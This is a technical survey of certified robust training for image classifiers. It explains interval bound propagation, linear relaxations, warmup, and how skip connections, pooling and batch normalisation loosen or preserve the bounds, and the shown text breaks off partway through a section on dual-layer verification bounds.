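# Certified robust training of networks with residual connections, pooling and batch normalisation

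## What certified training computes, and why the architecture matters

Certified training methods train a neural network so that a computer can afterwards prove, one input at a time, that no small change to the input alters the network's prediction. Most of the work concerns image classifiers. Certified training began as a response to the discovery in 2013 that tiny, carefully chosen changes to an image, called adversarial perturbations, can make an accurate classifier give a wrong answer. The proofs use guaranteed lower and upper bounds on the values inside the network, which an algorithm computes layer by layer (bound propagation). Early methods computed these bounds for networks whose layers form a plain chain. The networks that practitioners prefer also have skip connections, pooling and batch normalisation, and each of these affects how the bounds are computed or how loose they become.

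### The guarantee and the training problem

A certificate always refers to a stated set of changes. In nearly all certified training an adversary may alter every input value independently, by at most a perturbation radius ε. For an image $x$ the input region is the box

$$B(x) = \{x' : |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon \text{ for every } i\},$$

which mathematicians describe as a ball in the l-infinity norm, the norm that measures a change by its largest single entry. With pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, a radius of 8/255 lets each colour value move by eight of its 255 steps. A rotated picture usually lies far outside this box, and the certificate does not cover it.

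The classifier computes a score, called a logit, for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. It is robust at $x$ if the correct class keeps the highest score everywhere in $B(x)$. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs for which a verifier proves this, and certified error is the remainder. Both therefore depend on the verifier as well as the network. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) reports two certified errors at radius 2/255 for the same trained network on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes): 55.88% with a bounding method that needs little computation, and 49.98% with a solver that needs far more.

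To obtain such a network one would like to choose the weights θ that minimise the average worst-case loss:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,t)}\Big[\max_{x' \in B(x)} L(f_\theta(x'), t)\Big],$$

where $t$ is the correct class and $L$ the usual classification loss. The trouble is the inner maximum. Most of these networks use ReLU neurons, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. If one knew which neurons were on and which were off, the network would be an affine function and its worst margin easy to find, but $n$ neurons allow up to $2^n$ on-off patterns. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no algorithm handles all cases in polynomial time unless P = NP. In practice their solver could need several hours for one input to a network of 300 neurons, according to Zhang, Weng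 and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*. Solvers have improved since, but training would have to repeat the calculation for every image in every pass over the data, and the largest CIFAR-10 network of Gowal and colleagues has about 230,000 hidden units.

Adversarial training replaces the maximum with a lower bound. It searches $B(x)$ for a damaging input, usually by following the gradient of the loss, and trains on whatever it finds. The search can miss the worst input. Gowal and colleagues show a handwritten digit for which 200 gradient steps from each of 10 random starts found only images that the network still classified as an eight, while exhaustive search of the same region found one that it classified as a two. Networks trained this way are also hard to verify. In *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025), a benchmark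 of certified training, an adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255 withstood strong attacks on 72.41% of test images, yet the verifier certified none of the first ten images it tried, with 1,000 seconds for each. This failure is not evidence that the images are vulnerable, but someone who needs a guarantee still does not have one.

Certified training instead replaces the maximum loss with an upper bound. If that bound is small, the true worst-case loss is small too, whatever attack anyone invents later. But a loose bound penalises the network for errors that no actual input produces.

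### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is the cheapest such bound. It keeps one lower and one upper number for each neuron. For an affine layer $Wz + b$, which covers fully connected and convolutional layers, the rule is simplest in terms of the centre μ and radius $r$ of each interval:

$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r,$$

with the absolute value taken entry by entry. The new limits are $\mu' - r'$ and $\mu' + r'$. The absolute value is there because a negative weight flips an interval without shrinking it: in the worst case each incoming value sits at whichever end pushes the output furthest. A ReLU never decreases, so for the activation one applies it to the lower limit and to the upper limit separately. The whole calculation costs about as much as two ordinary passes through the network.

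The benchmark paper by Mao and colleagues uses the toy network $y = 2 - \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$ as an example, with both inputs in [-1, 1]. The sum has centre 0 and radius 1 + 1 = 2, so it lies in [-2, 2]. The ReLU turns this into [0, 2], and subtracting from 2 gives [0, 2] again, so $y$ is never negative for permitted inputs.

The interval bound is exact here, but it is often loose because an interval records a neuron's range and not how the neuron depends on the inputs. Suppose one layer computes $a = x_1 + x_2$ and $b = x_1 - x_2$, and the next computes $a + b$. The true result is $2x_1$, which lies in [-2, 2]. IBP treats $a$ and $b$ as if each could vary independently over [-2, 2], and returns [-4, 4]. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) generalises this. For two linear layers the exact radius is $|W_2 W_1|\varepsilon$,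 while IBP computes $|W_2||W_1|\varepsilon$, in which terms of opposite sign no longer cancel. The paper also gives a small ReLU network in which the wrong class always trails the right one by at least 0.3, but the interval bound allows it to lead by 0.6, so IBP cannot prove that the network is robust.

Gowal and colleagues turn bounds into a training loss by setting the correct class's score to its lower limit and every other class's score to its upper limit, then applying the ordinary cross-entropy loss to these pessimistic scores. They combine the result with the loss on the clean image, shifting weight from the clean term to the pessimistic one as training proceeds. A small refinement is to bound the differences between class scores directly by merging the subtraction into the last linear layer, because bounding each score separately and subtracting afterwards would lose further cancellation.

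### Linear relaxation

A tighter family of bounds keeps track of the inputs. Affine layers need no approximation here, so all the work is in the ReLU. Let its input $z$ lie in $[l, u]$. If $l \ge 0$ the neuron is always on and its output is exactly $z$; if $u \le 0$ the output is exactly 0. When $l < 0 < u$ the neuron is unstable, and no single line matches its bent graph. One then encloses the graph between two lines, a linear relaxation:

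$$\alpha z \;\le\; \text{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u-l}\,(z - l), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

The upper line passes through the endpoints $(l, 0)$ and $(u, u)$. The lower line passes through the origin, and any slope from 0 to 1 is valid. *TorchLean* (2026), a formalisation of neural networks in the proof assistant Lean, notes that slope 0 guarantees only that the output is not negative, and that slope 1 is tightest when $z$ is likely to be positive.

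CROWN, the method of Zhang and colleagues, works backwards from the output. It replaces each neuron with its upper or lower linear bound, depending on the sign of the neuron's coefficient, until only an affine expression in the inputs remains. The maximum and minimum of such an expression over a box are easy to compute. For the pair of layers above, the expression is $2x_1$, which gives the exact range.

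The choice of slope can greatly affect the bound. In the toy network, $z = x_1 + x_2$ lies in [-2, 2], and the upper line $z/2 + 1$ gives $y \ge 1 - z/2$, whose minimum is 0, as before. The lower line gives $y \le 2 - \alpha z$, whose maximum is $2 + 2\alpha$. With slope 0 this is 2, the exact value, but with slope 1 it is 4, which is worse than the plain interval bound. Zhang and colleagues choose the slope that leaves the least area between the line and the ReLU. Slopes 0 and 1 tie here, and their rule then selects 1. Later verifiers therefore treat the slopes as parameters and tune them by gradient steps on the final bound. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) describes this procedure in detail.

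Training on tighter bounds mostly does not produce better networks. Mao and colleagues report in their 2023 analysis that IBP training consistently beats training on more precise bounds, and they cite earlier work that attributes this to precise bounds being harder to optimise. Another part of the explanation is that the weights adapt during training, so that the interval bound becomes nearly tight. On the MNIST handwritten digits at radius 0.3, an IBP-trained network of Gowal and colleagues has a certified error of 8.21% when verified with intervals alone and 8.05% with the slower solver. IBP training also lowers accuracy on clean images. In the benchmark of Mao and colleagues, a network trained with IBP at radius 8/255 on CIFAR-10 has 48.51% clean accuracy, compared with 91.27% for the same architecture under standard training.

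*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) nevertheless places IBP at the core of all recent leading methods. Many of these methods use a less strict version of it, for instance by propagating only a small box inside the input region or by blending the interval loss with an attack loss. Their training loss is then no longer a true upper bound on the worst-case loss, but certification is still rigorous because a separate verifier produces the proof after training.

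### Warmup

IBP training tends to fail if it starts at the full radius. When Gowal and colleagues tried this on MNIST at radius 0.4, no model got above 11.35% accuracy, which is what a network scores by predicting "one" for every image. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, trace much of the difficulty to the random initial weights. With a common method of initialisation, the average gap between upper and lower bounds grows by a factor of $\sqrt{n}/4$ at each layer, where $n$ is the number of inputs to each neuron. The factor is about 45 for a layer with 32,768 inputs, so after a few such layers the bounds are too wide to guide training.

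The standard remedy is warmup, which starts at radius zero (ordinary training) and gradually raises the radius to its target. Warmup can take up much of the training run. Gowal and colleagues reached the full radius on CIFAR-10 only after 55,000 of 100,000 steps, and one later method that Shi and colleagues cite used 900 of its 2,000 epochs (passes over the data) for warmup. A component that widens the bounds may need a longer warmup, so two architectures trained on the same schedule can produce different results for that reason alone.

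### Skip connections, pooling and batch normalisation

A skip connection carries a layer's output past one or more layers and either adds it to a later value or concatenates the two. In a residual block, the most common form, the layers compute $F(x)$ and the block outputs $x + F(x)$, so the layers only need to learn a correction to $x$. The skip connection also gives gradients a short path back to the early layers, which is a large part of why engineers can train networks a hundred layers deep. Interval arithmetic can give loose bounds on $x + F(x)$ because it adds the ranges of $x$ and $F(x)$ as if they varied independently, although both depend on the same inputs.

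Pooling replaces each small patch of a layer's output with one number, either the average or the maximum. This reduces the computation in later layers, lets each later neuron depend on a wider part of the image, and reduces the effect of small shifts. Average pooling is linear, so it needs no relaxation, but max pooling needs its own because the position of the largest entry can change across the input region.

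Batch normalisation normalises each channel using a mean and variance, then applies a learned scale and offset. It makes ordinary training faster and steadier. Its inventors attributed this to more stable layer inputs, while Shi and colleagues cite a later explanation, that it makes the loss surface smoother. At test time the mean and variance are fixed, so the operation is an affine map. During training they come from the current batch, so the bounds for one image depend on the other images in the batch.

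The rules above also assume that each layer takes input only from the layer before it, which isn't true of a network with skip connections. Verifiers that support skip connections represent the network as a computational graph, a directed graph of operations without cycles, in which one value can be an input to several later operations. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) defines such graphs broadly enough to include residual networks and transformers. Verifiers still differ in which operations they support. The operations that LeCates and Wu list for their verifier in March 2026 include addition and batch normalisation but not pooling. Training research covers a narrower range of architectures. The benchmark of Mao and colleagues follows recent practice and uses every method to train CNN-7, a seven-layer convolutional network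 without skip connections.

### Certificates that ignore the architecture

Randomised smoothing avoids these problems because it treats the network as a black box, so it works with any architecture. It adds random noise to the input many times, runs the network on each noisy copy, and returns the most frequent answer. A statistical argument then uses the vote shares to calculate a radius within which the majority should not change. The certificate has a small, stated chance of being wrong, and it applies to the majority vote rather than to the original network. Shi and colleagues add that the sampling takes a lot of computation at test time, and that the method suits perturbations measured by Euclidean distance but has fundamental limitations for the l-infinity box.

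A certificate from bound propagation is deterministic and covers every point of the input region, subject only to floating-point rounding errors. But bound propagation needs a valid rule for every operation in the network. *Position* (2025), a critique of how much security such certificates provide, reports that until very recently these methods were heavily limited in the architectures they could handle.

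### Kinds of evidence

A derivation can show whether a bound is valid for all weights, and sometimes how fast it widens. It cannot predict certified accuracy, because the bound's width depends on the weights, which change during training. Tests on already trained networks measure tightness only for those networks' weights, so they cannot predict certified accuracy either. A large training run shows that a given architecture can reach a given certified accuracy, though architecture, schedule and tuning usually change together between runs. Ablations, which change one component and keep the rest fixed, come closest to isolating a cause, but only for the datasets and radii tested.

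Comparisons between architectures, like other benchmarks, are reliable only if the weaker entries are also run carefully. Mao and colleagues reran IBP on CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255 with better tuning and a common verifier, and its certified accuracy was 55.99%, against 52.85% in the literature. That 3.14-point difference is larger than the gaps between the published results of three newer methods in the same table (SABR, STAPS and MTL-IBP), which lie within 0.4 points of one another.

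## What can be derived about each component

Interval bound propagation handles a network one operation at a time. Gowal and colleagues define a neuron's new bounds as the exact minimum and maximum of the operation over the box of incoming intervals, so each operation's bounds are tight when it is considered alone. The bounds become loose when a later operation combines values that depend on the same inputs.

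ReLU and batch normalisation with a fixed mean and variance act on one value at a time, so if the input interval is the tightest possible, the output interval is too. Additions, averages, maxima and affine layers combine several values, and their output intervals can be too wide even when every input interval is the tightest possible. This is called the dependency problem in interval arithmetic. It can't arise if every variable occurs only once in the whole formula, but in a residual block $x + F(x)$ the input always occurs at least twice.

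### Addition at a skip connection

The smallest useful example has one input and one ReLU:

$$y = x - \text{ReLU}(x), \qquad x \in [-1, 1].$$

A residual block with input $x \in [-1, 1]$ and branch $F(x) = -\text{ReLU}(x)$ outputs $y = x + F(x)$. For negative $x$, the ReLU outputs 0 and $y = x$. For positive $x$, the two terms cancel and $y = 0$, so the true range of $y$ is [-1, 0]. IBP bounds the branch by [-1, 0], adds the interval [-1, 1] from the skip connection, and returns [-2, 1]. Neither end is attainable, because each would need different values of $x$ in the two paths. Reaching -2 would need $x = -1$ on the skip connection and $x = 1$ in the branch, and reaching 1 would need $x = 1$ on the skip connection and $x \le 0$ in the branch. The IBP interval is three times as wide as the true range and too loose to prove that $y$ never exceeds 0.

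IBP's bounds depend on the formula as well as the function. The same function can be written as $y = -\text{ReLU}(-x)$, in which $x$ occurs once, and IBP then returns exactly [-1, 0]. A real block with thousands of neurons generally cannot be rewritten this way.

The bend in the ReLU does not cause the loose bound either, because the bound is loose even when the neuron is always on. If $x$ lies in [0.5, 0.7], $y$ is exactly 0, but IBP subtracts the interval [0.5, 0.7] from itself and gets [-0.2, 0.2].

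To see how this accumulates over many blocks, one needs a measure of growth. Shi and colleagues divide the average width of the intervals (upper limit minus lower limit) after a layer by the average width before it. They call the ratio the difference gain; the term used here is width gain. For a plain layer with random weights $w$, symmetric about zero, and $n$ inputs per neuron, they derive

$$\text{width gain} = \frac{n}{2}\,\mathbb{E}|w|.$$

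The affine part adds up $n$ incoming widths, each multiplied by the absolute value of a weight. The factor ½ comes from the ReLU. With symmetric weights, the intervals $[l, u]$ and $[-u, -l]$ are equally likely, and their widths after the ReLU sum to $u - l$, so the average is half the original width. Shi and colleagues propose drawing the initial weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sqrt{2\pi}/n$, which makes the gain exactly 1.

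At a skip connection, the interval widths of the input and the branch output add. If the incoming intervals have average width $w$ and the branch has gain $g$, the sum has average width $w + gw$, so the block has gain $1 + g$. Shi and colleagues work out the case $g = 1$, where the block's gain is 2. Eight such blocks in a row widen the intervals by a factor of $2^8 = 256$, whereas the same eight branches without skip connections have a gain of 1. A perturbation radius of 1/255 gives intervals of width 2/255, which the eight blocks would widen to about 2, twice the range of a pixel value.

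The addition of widths is exact and needs no statistical assumption, but the figure of 256 assumes that every skip connection passes its value on unchanged, that $g$ is the same in all eight blocks, and that nothing rescales or clips the sum. Where the skip connection has its own layer with gain $s$, as in blocks that change the resolution, the block's gain is $s + g$. The value of $g$ depends on the weights and on which neurons are on. Many residual networks also apply a ReLU after the addition, which can narrow the intervals but not widen them. The growth is very sensitive to $g$. With $g = 1/8$, eight blocks widen the intervals only by a factor of $(9/8)^8$, or about 2.6.

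A wide IBP interval can be exact. If every branch computes $F(x) = x$, the network multiplies its input by 256, and the IBP interval, which is 256 times as wide as the input interval, is exact. If every branch instead computes $F(x) = -x$, the first block, and therefore the network, outputs 0 for every input, but IBP still returns an interval 256 times as wide as the input interval. Both networks have $g = 1$. Mao and colleagues measure looseness separately with a ratio they call tightness, which is the width of the smallest interval that contains all true outputs divided by the width of the IBP interval. Tightness is 1 for the first network and 0 for the second.

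If a branch is a single linear layer $W$ and its inputs vary independently with radii $r$, the true output radius is $|I + W|\,r$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, while IBP computes $(I + |W|)\,r$. The two matrices differ only where a diagonal entry of $W$ is negative. If that entry is -0.5, the branch cancels half of the neuron's own value, so the true factor is 0.5, but IBP uses 1.5. The addition therefore loosens the bound only where the branch subtracts from the value carried by the skip connection. In branches with several layers, IBP also misses cancellation inside the branch, as it does in any chain of layers.

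Shi and colleagues suggest correcting the growth by halving the weights that follow each residual connection. This is equivalent to passing on $(x + F(x))/2$, which brings the gain back to 1 when $g = 1$. It also halves the signal, so the intervals are no tighter relative to the true range; Mao and colleagues point out that rescaling the weights leaves tightness unchanged. The correction can still keep the intervals at a manageable size when training starts.

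The same sum appears in a bound on the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a function can stretch the distance between two inputs. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, derives that the constant of a residual block is at most 1 plus the constant of its branch. For $y = x - \text{ReLU}(x)$ this gives 2, although the function's steepest slope is 1. This bound also assumes the worst case in each path and ignores the cancellation between them.

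Skip connections that concatenate rather than add lose no precision at the join, because they only place two sets of intervals side by side. The dependency problem arises in the next step, when an affine layer combines the two sets.

### Pooling

Average pooling is an affine operation with equal positive weights, so the output interval runs from the average of the lower limits to the average of the upper limits. *CNN-Cert* (Boopathy, Weng and colleagues, 2018), a verifier for convolutional networks, uses this rule. For max pooling, *Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks* (2017) takes the largest lower limit and the largest upper limit as the limits of the output. If two pooled neurons lie in [0, 4] and [1, 2], their average lies in [0.5, 3] and their maximum in [1, 4].

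Both results are exact if the two neurons vary independently. The maximum is never below 1, because the second neuron is never below 1, and it equals 1 when both neurons are at their lowest. It equals 4 when the first neuron is at its highest.

Pooling does not make interval widths grow the way repeated additions do. Average pooling gives the mean of the incoming widths, here 2.5. Max pooling can give more than the mean, as it does here with 3, but never more than the width of the widest incoming interval. This is because the neuron with the largest upper limit has a lower limit no higher than the largest lower limit, so its interval is at least as wide as the output. If all incoming intervals have the same width, both operations preserve it.

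Pooled neurons are rarely independent, though, because they are adjacent and depend on nearly the same pixels. Take $a = x_1 + x_2$ and $b = x_1 - x_2$ again, with both inputs in [-1, 1], so that $a$ and $b$ each lie in [-2, 2]. Their average is $x_1$, which lies in [-1, 1], and their maximum is $x_1 + |x_2|$, which lies in [-1, 2]. The interval rule gives [-2, 2] for both.

Max pooling preserves exact upper limits however strongly the neurons depend on each other, because the highest value that any pooled neuron can reach is also the highest value that the maximum can reach. But the computed lower limit may be too low, because the neurons may be unable to reach their lowest values together. With average pooling, both limits can be loose. *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verifying Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) notes that if one neuron's lower limit exceeds the upper limits of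 all the others, the maximum is that neuron, so max pooling loses no precision in that case.

When pooling windows overlap, one neuron contributes to two outputs. The same paper has an example with three neurons in [-2, 2], [-3, 3] and [-4, 4]. One window covers the first two and another covers the last two, so the maxima lie in [-2, 3] and [-3, 4], and adding these intervals bounds their sum by [-5, 7]. A linear program that keeps the relations between the neurons lowers the upper limit to 6.5. The gap arises because the neurons share inputs, so the middle one can't be at 3 while the last is at 4. If the neurons were independent, the sum could reach 7 even with overlapping windows.

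Overlap between pooling windows causes its own loss of precision when the next layer subtracts one maximum from another. With three independent neurons in the same intervals, IBP bounds the first maximum minus the second by [-6, 6]. Reaching 6 would require the shared neuron to be at 3 in one window and -3 in the other, and the true upper limit is 5. Trained networks will usually contain such subtractions because convolutional layers have weights of both signs.

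Software that has no rule for the maximum can build one from a ReLU. *A Tool for Neural Network Global Robustness Certification and Training* (2022) uses the identity

$$\max(t, r) = r + \text{ReLU}(t - r)$$

and applies it repeatedly for larger windows. The identity suits methods that track how values depend on $r$. For plain intervals it is a poor choice, because $r$ occurs twice. With $t$ in [0, 4] and $r$ in [1, 2] it gives [1, 5] instead of [1, 4], and if the two swap roles it gives [0, 6]. Verifiers based on linear relaxation can also bound the maximum directly between two linear functions.

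Networks for certified training often have no pooling layers. *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (Wong, Metzen and colleagues, 2018) instead shrinks feature maps with strided convolutions, which apply the filter only at some positions. A strided convolution is an affine layer, so it needs no new rule. However, its weights are learned, so its width gain can exceed 1, unlike that of average pooling.

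### Batch normalisation with fixed statistics

At test time, batch normalisation computes

$$\text{BN}(z) = \gamma\,\frac{z - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta,$$

where the scale γ and offset β are learned, and μ and σ are the stored mean and standard deviation of the channel. In practice σ includes a small constant that prevents division by zero. The operation multiplies the width of an interval by $|\gamma|/\sigma$ and shifts it; if γ is negative, the lower and upper limits change places.

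One can also fold the operation into the affine layer before it, which then has weights $(\gamma/\sigma)W$ and offset $\gamma(b - \mu)/\sigma + \beta$. Folding does not change the interval bounds, because it multiplies all of a neuron's weights by the same number, so no new cancellation can occur. The shift given by Boopathy and colleagues is the one to implement. The appendix of Wong and colleagues omits the factor γ on the mean, which would misplace the interval whenever γ differs from 1 and μ from 0.

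With γ = 1, a standard deviation σ of 0.25 makes all intervals in the channel four times as wide, and a σ of 2 halves their width. Batch normalisation scales the true range by the same factor, so the tightness stays the same by the measure of Mao and colleagues, although Shi and colleagues describe the bounds as looser whenever σ is below 1. The rescaled width is arguably more informative because it expresses the uncertainty about one image in units of the typical difference between images. A width of 0.1 is modest in a channel with a σ of 1 but large in one with a σ of 0.05.

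Multiplying all weights of a layer by a constant scales both the interval widths and σ by that constant, so batch normalisation cancels it. This affects the initialisation with gain 1, which works by making the weights small. For a layer with 1,152 inputs per neuron, each with a standard deviation of 1 across images, the outputs have a typical standard deviation of $\sqrt{2\pi/1152}$, or about 0.07. Batch normalisation then widens the intervals about 13.5-fold, which removes the benefit of the small weights at that point. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that batch normalisation may weaken their initialisation, though they still measure tighter bounds with it in the first epochs.

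Inside a residual block the rescaling is not neutral, because it applies to the branch and not to the skip connection. If the branch ends in batch normalisation with the same scale and standard deviation in every channel, the gain of the block is

$$1 + \frac{|\gamma|}{\sigma}\,g.$$

With $g = 1$, γ = 1 and σ = 0.25, the gain is 5 rather than 2, and eight blocks widen the intervals 390,625-fold. With γ = 0.1, the gain is 1.4 and eight blocks widen them about 15-fold. Training can therefore limit the growth directly by reducing the learned scale γ, but this weakens the branch.

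Subtracting the mean moves intervals towards zero, where ReLU neurons are unstable and linear relaxations are loosest. Over [-1, 1], the upper line rises up to 0.5 above the ReLU. Over [-0.2, 1.8], which has the same width, it rises at most 0.18 above it, and over an interval on one side of zero there is no gap. Wong and colleagues give this shift towards zero as a reason why batch normalisation loosens their bounds.

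For plain intervals, the same arithmetic supports arguments both for and against batch normalisation. A ReLU passes on the full width of an interval above zero, half the width of one centred on zero, and none of the width of one below zero. Centring therefore narrows the output of neurons that would have been always on and widens the output of neurons that would have been always off. Shi and colleagues count the second effect as an advantage, since IBP training tends to switch off too many neurons.

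### Batch normalisation with batch statistics

During training, μ and σ come from the current batch, so the other images in the batch can change even the sign of an image's normalised value. Suppose a channel has the value 3 for one image and 1 for the other in a batch of two. The mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, so the first image's value becomes +1. If the second image has the value 5 instead, the mean is 4 and the standard deviation is still 1, so the first image's value becomes -1 even though that image has not changed.

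When batch normalisation uses batch statistics, the prediction for an image $x$ depends on the other images in the batch, so a certificate for a single image is not defined. Wong and colleagues give this as the reason their method does not formally cover batch normalisation.

One could try to certify a whole batch at once, but the guarantee would hold only for that batch. The bounds would also be loose, because each value enters the numerator, the mean and the standard deviation. In the batch of two, let the first value vary over [2.9, 3.1] while the second stays at 1. The first value always normalises to 1, but interval arithmetic gives [0.85, 1.15] for the numerator, [0.95, 1.05] for the standard deviation and about [0.81, 1.21] for the quotient.

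The usual remedy treats training and testing differently. In training, Shi and colleagues compute μ and σ from the unperturbed images and treat them as constants while propagating the intervals. The resulting loss includes the perturbation's effect on the image's own values, but not its effect on the statistics. It bounds the worst-case loss of a network with those particular constants, which change from batch to batch and differ from those used in testing. Wong and colleagues therefore call the use of batch statistics in training a heuristic.

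At test time the network uses fixed running averages of μ and σ collected during training, so batch normalisation is again an affine map and the network is again a function of a single image. The verifier computes its bounds for this function. Its proof does not depend on how the weights were found, so a heuristic in training cannot invalidate it. Boopathy and colleagues make the same point about dropout, which randomly disables neurons during training. Dropout can change which network training produces, but not whether a certificate for that network is valid.

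The heuristic can affect how many images the verifier certifies. If σ was 0.5 in the training batches and the stored average is 0.4, the intervals at test time are 25% wider than those the network trained on.

The argument holds only if the deployed network computes exactly the function that the verifier analysed. If an operator leaves the network in training mode or re-estimates the stored statistics on new data, the old certificates no longer apply, even though the learned weights have not changed.

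### How training changes the bounds

These rules all hold for any weights, but the numbers they produce depend on the weights, which change during training. The tightness of interval bounds at initialisation can therefore be misleading, because it suggests that the bounds are useless for deep networks. For a two-layer linear network with random normal weights and 500 hidden neurons, Mao and colleagues derive a tightness of about 0.056, so the IBP interval is on average some 18 times too wide. They also prove that tightness at initialisation falls exponentially with depth.

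Their measurements after training look quite different. They trained the same four-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 in several ways and estimated its tightness from very small boxes around images. At radius 2/255, tightness was 0.001 after adversarial training and 0.803 after IBP training. With the same interval rules, the bounds were therefore about 1,000 times the necessary width for the adversarially trained network and about 1.25 times for the IBP-trained one. The IBP-trained network had lower clean accuracy, at 63.0% against 81.2%.

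Mao and colleagues prove that, in deep linear networks, a small gradient step that reduces the extra loss due to the perturbation does not reduce tightness. The proof requires conditions on the gradients and requires tightness to be the same for every pair of input and output. It does not establish how much tightness will rise or how much accuracy the network will lose.

Training could adapt a residual network by shrinking the gain $g$ of each branch or lowering the scale γ at the end of the branch, either of which would slow the growth of the widths. It could also remove the negative diagonal entries that make the addition lossy, which would make the intervals tighter but not necessarily narrower. Each of these changes restricts what the block can compute. The formula $1 + g$ does not predict which of them will happen, or whether the restricted network will still classify well.

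## Proofs for general networks: dual layers

Interval arithmetic bounds a residual block loosely because it treats the skip connection and the branch as independent. Linear relaxation can account for the input they share, but early training methods based on it covered only plain chains of layers. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, replaced every ReLU with a linear relaxation, which turns the search for the worst input into a linear program. They bounded the program's value without solving it, using one backward pass through a slightly modified copy of the network.

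A year later, Wong and colleagues extended this to networks with arbitrary skip connections. Their method uses a rule, which they call a dual layer, for each type of operation. Each rule has to be derived only once, and software then combines the rules for any network built from those operations. In *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks* (2018), Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues had already derived a similar bound for many activation functions, but they derived it for layered networks and used it only to verify existing networks.

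### Regrouping the constraints

Wong and colleagues write the network as

$$z_i = \sum_{j=1}^{i-1} f_{ij}(z_j), \qquad i = 2, \dots, k,$$

where $z_1$ is the perturbed image, $z_k$ holds the class scores, and $f_{ij}$ is the operation that leads from layer $j$ to layer $i$. In a plain chain each sum has a single term, and a skip connection adds another. A "layer" here is any single operation, so an affine map, a normalisation and a ReLU count as three.

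Let $c$ be the vector with 1 for the correct class, -1 for one wrong class and 0 elsewhere. Then $c^T z_k$ is the margin by which the correct class's score exceeds the wrong one's. A positive lower bound on this margin over the input region proves that the network never predicts that wrong class there.

Duality gives such a bound. We assign each layer a vector of multipliers $\nu_i$ and add $\nu_i^T\big(z_i - \sum_j f_{ij}(z_j)\big)$ to the margin. The bracket is zero for values that the network computes, so the margin does not change. We then drop the equations $z_i = \sum_j f_{ij}(z_j)$ and minimise over the $z_i$ freely. This can only lower the minimum, so the result is a valid lower bound for any choice of multipliers.

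The free minimisation leads to convex conjugates. The conjugate of a function $f$ is

$$f^*(y) = \max_x \; x^T y - f(x),$$

the largest amount by which the linear function with slope $y$ exceeds $f$. To apply this to an equation, one represents the equation by an indicator function, which is 0 where the equation holds and infinite elsewhere. In a plain chain one can conjugate each layer's indicator on its own. With skip connections this fails, because the input of a residual block occurs in the equation for the branch and again in the equation for the sum. The indicators share a variable, so one cannot pick the worst value for one equation without fixing it in the other.

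Lemma 1 of Wong and colleagues gets round this by grouping the terms by value instead of by equation. Everything that involves $z_i$ goes into one expression:

$$\chi_i^*(-\nu_i, \nu_{i+1:k}) = \max_{z_i}\Big[-\nu_i^T z_i + \sum_{j>i} \nu_j^T f_{ji}(z_i)\Big].$$

The sum runs over all later layers that use $z_i$. Each expression contains only one variable, so one can maximise them separately. For the input of a residual block, the expression includes both the branch and the skip connection, and $z_i$ has the same value in both.

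### The bound

These maxima can still be hard to compute, so Theorem 1 allows an upper bound on each. A dual layer consists of a rule $\nu_i = \sum_{j>i} g_{ij}(\nu_j)$ for the multipliers and a function $h_i$ that is at least as large as $\chi_i^*$ whenever the multipliers follow the rule. Starting from $\nu_k = -c$, the rules determine all the other multipliers, and the theorem guarantees

$$c^T z_k \;\ge\; J = -\nu_1^T x - \varepsilon \|\nu_1\|_1 - \sum_{i=1}^{k-1} h_i(\nu_i, \dots, \nu_k)$$

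for every image in the input region. The rules $g_{ij}$ form a second network, the dual network, which runs from the class scores back to the image. Its output, with the sign reversed, gives the slopes of a linear function that lies below the margin. The term $-\nu_1^T x$ is the linear part of this function at the clean image. The next term is the most that a perturbation can take away: each pixel moves by ε in the harmful direction, which costs ε times the sum of the absolute slopes. The functions $h_i$ contain the constants, namely the layers' offsets and whatever the relaxations give up. For perturbations measured by Euclidean distance, the Euclidean norm of $\nu_1$ replaces the sum of absolute values.

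The dual layers for the common operations are short.

| Operation | Rule for the multipliers | Term $h$ | Exact? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affine map, $z_{i+1} = W_i z_i + b_i$ | $\nu_i = W_i^T \nu_{i+1}$ | $b_i^T \nu_{i+1}$ | Yes |
| Batch normalisation with fixed statistics | $\nu_i = (\gamma/\sigma)\,\nu_{i+1}$ in each channel | $(\beta - \gamma\mu/\sigma)^T \nu_{i+1}$ | Yes |
| ReLU | $\nu_i = D_i \nu_{i+1}$ | $-\sum_{\text{unstable } n} l_n [\nu_{i,n}]_+$ | Only without unstable neurons |
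| Affine map from $z_j$, with $z_j$ also added to $z_i$ | $\nu_j = W_j^T \nu_{j+1} + \nu_i$ | $b_j^T \nu_{j+1}$ | Yes |

For the affine map, the expression to maximise is a linear function of $z_i$ plus the offset term. It has a maximum only if the slope in $z_i$ is zero. Setting the slope to zero gives the rule and leaves only the offset term. Batch normalisation with fixed statistics is a special case of the affine map, and its dual layer adds no looseness.

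In the ReLU rule, $D_i$ is a diagonal matrix whose entry is 0 for a neuron that is always off, 1 for one that is always on, and $u/(u-l)$ for an unstable one, where $l$ and $u$ are the lower and upper limits of the neuron's input. $[\nu]_+$ is the positive part of $\nu$. Since $l$ is negative for an unstable neuron, each such neuron can only lower the bound. The rule uses the slope of the relaxation's upper line, $u/(u-l)$, for the lower line too. Other lower slopes would be valid, but Wong and Kolter chose this one mainly because it makes the backward pass linear.

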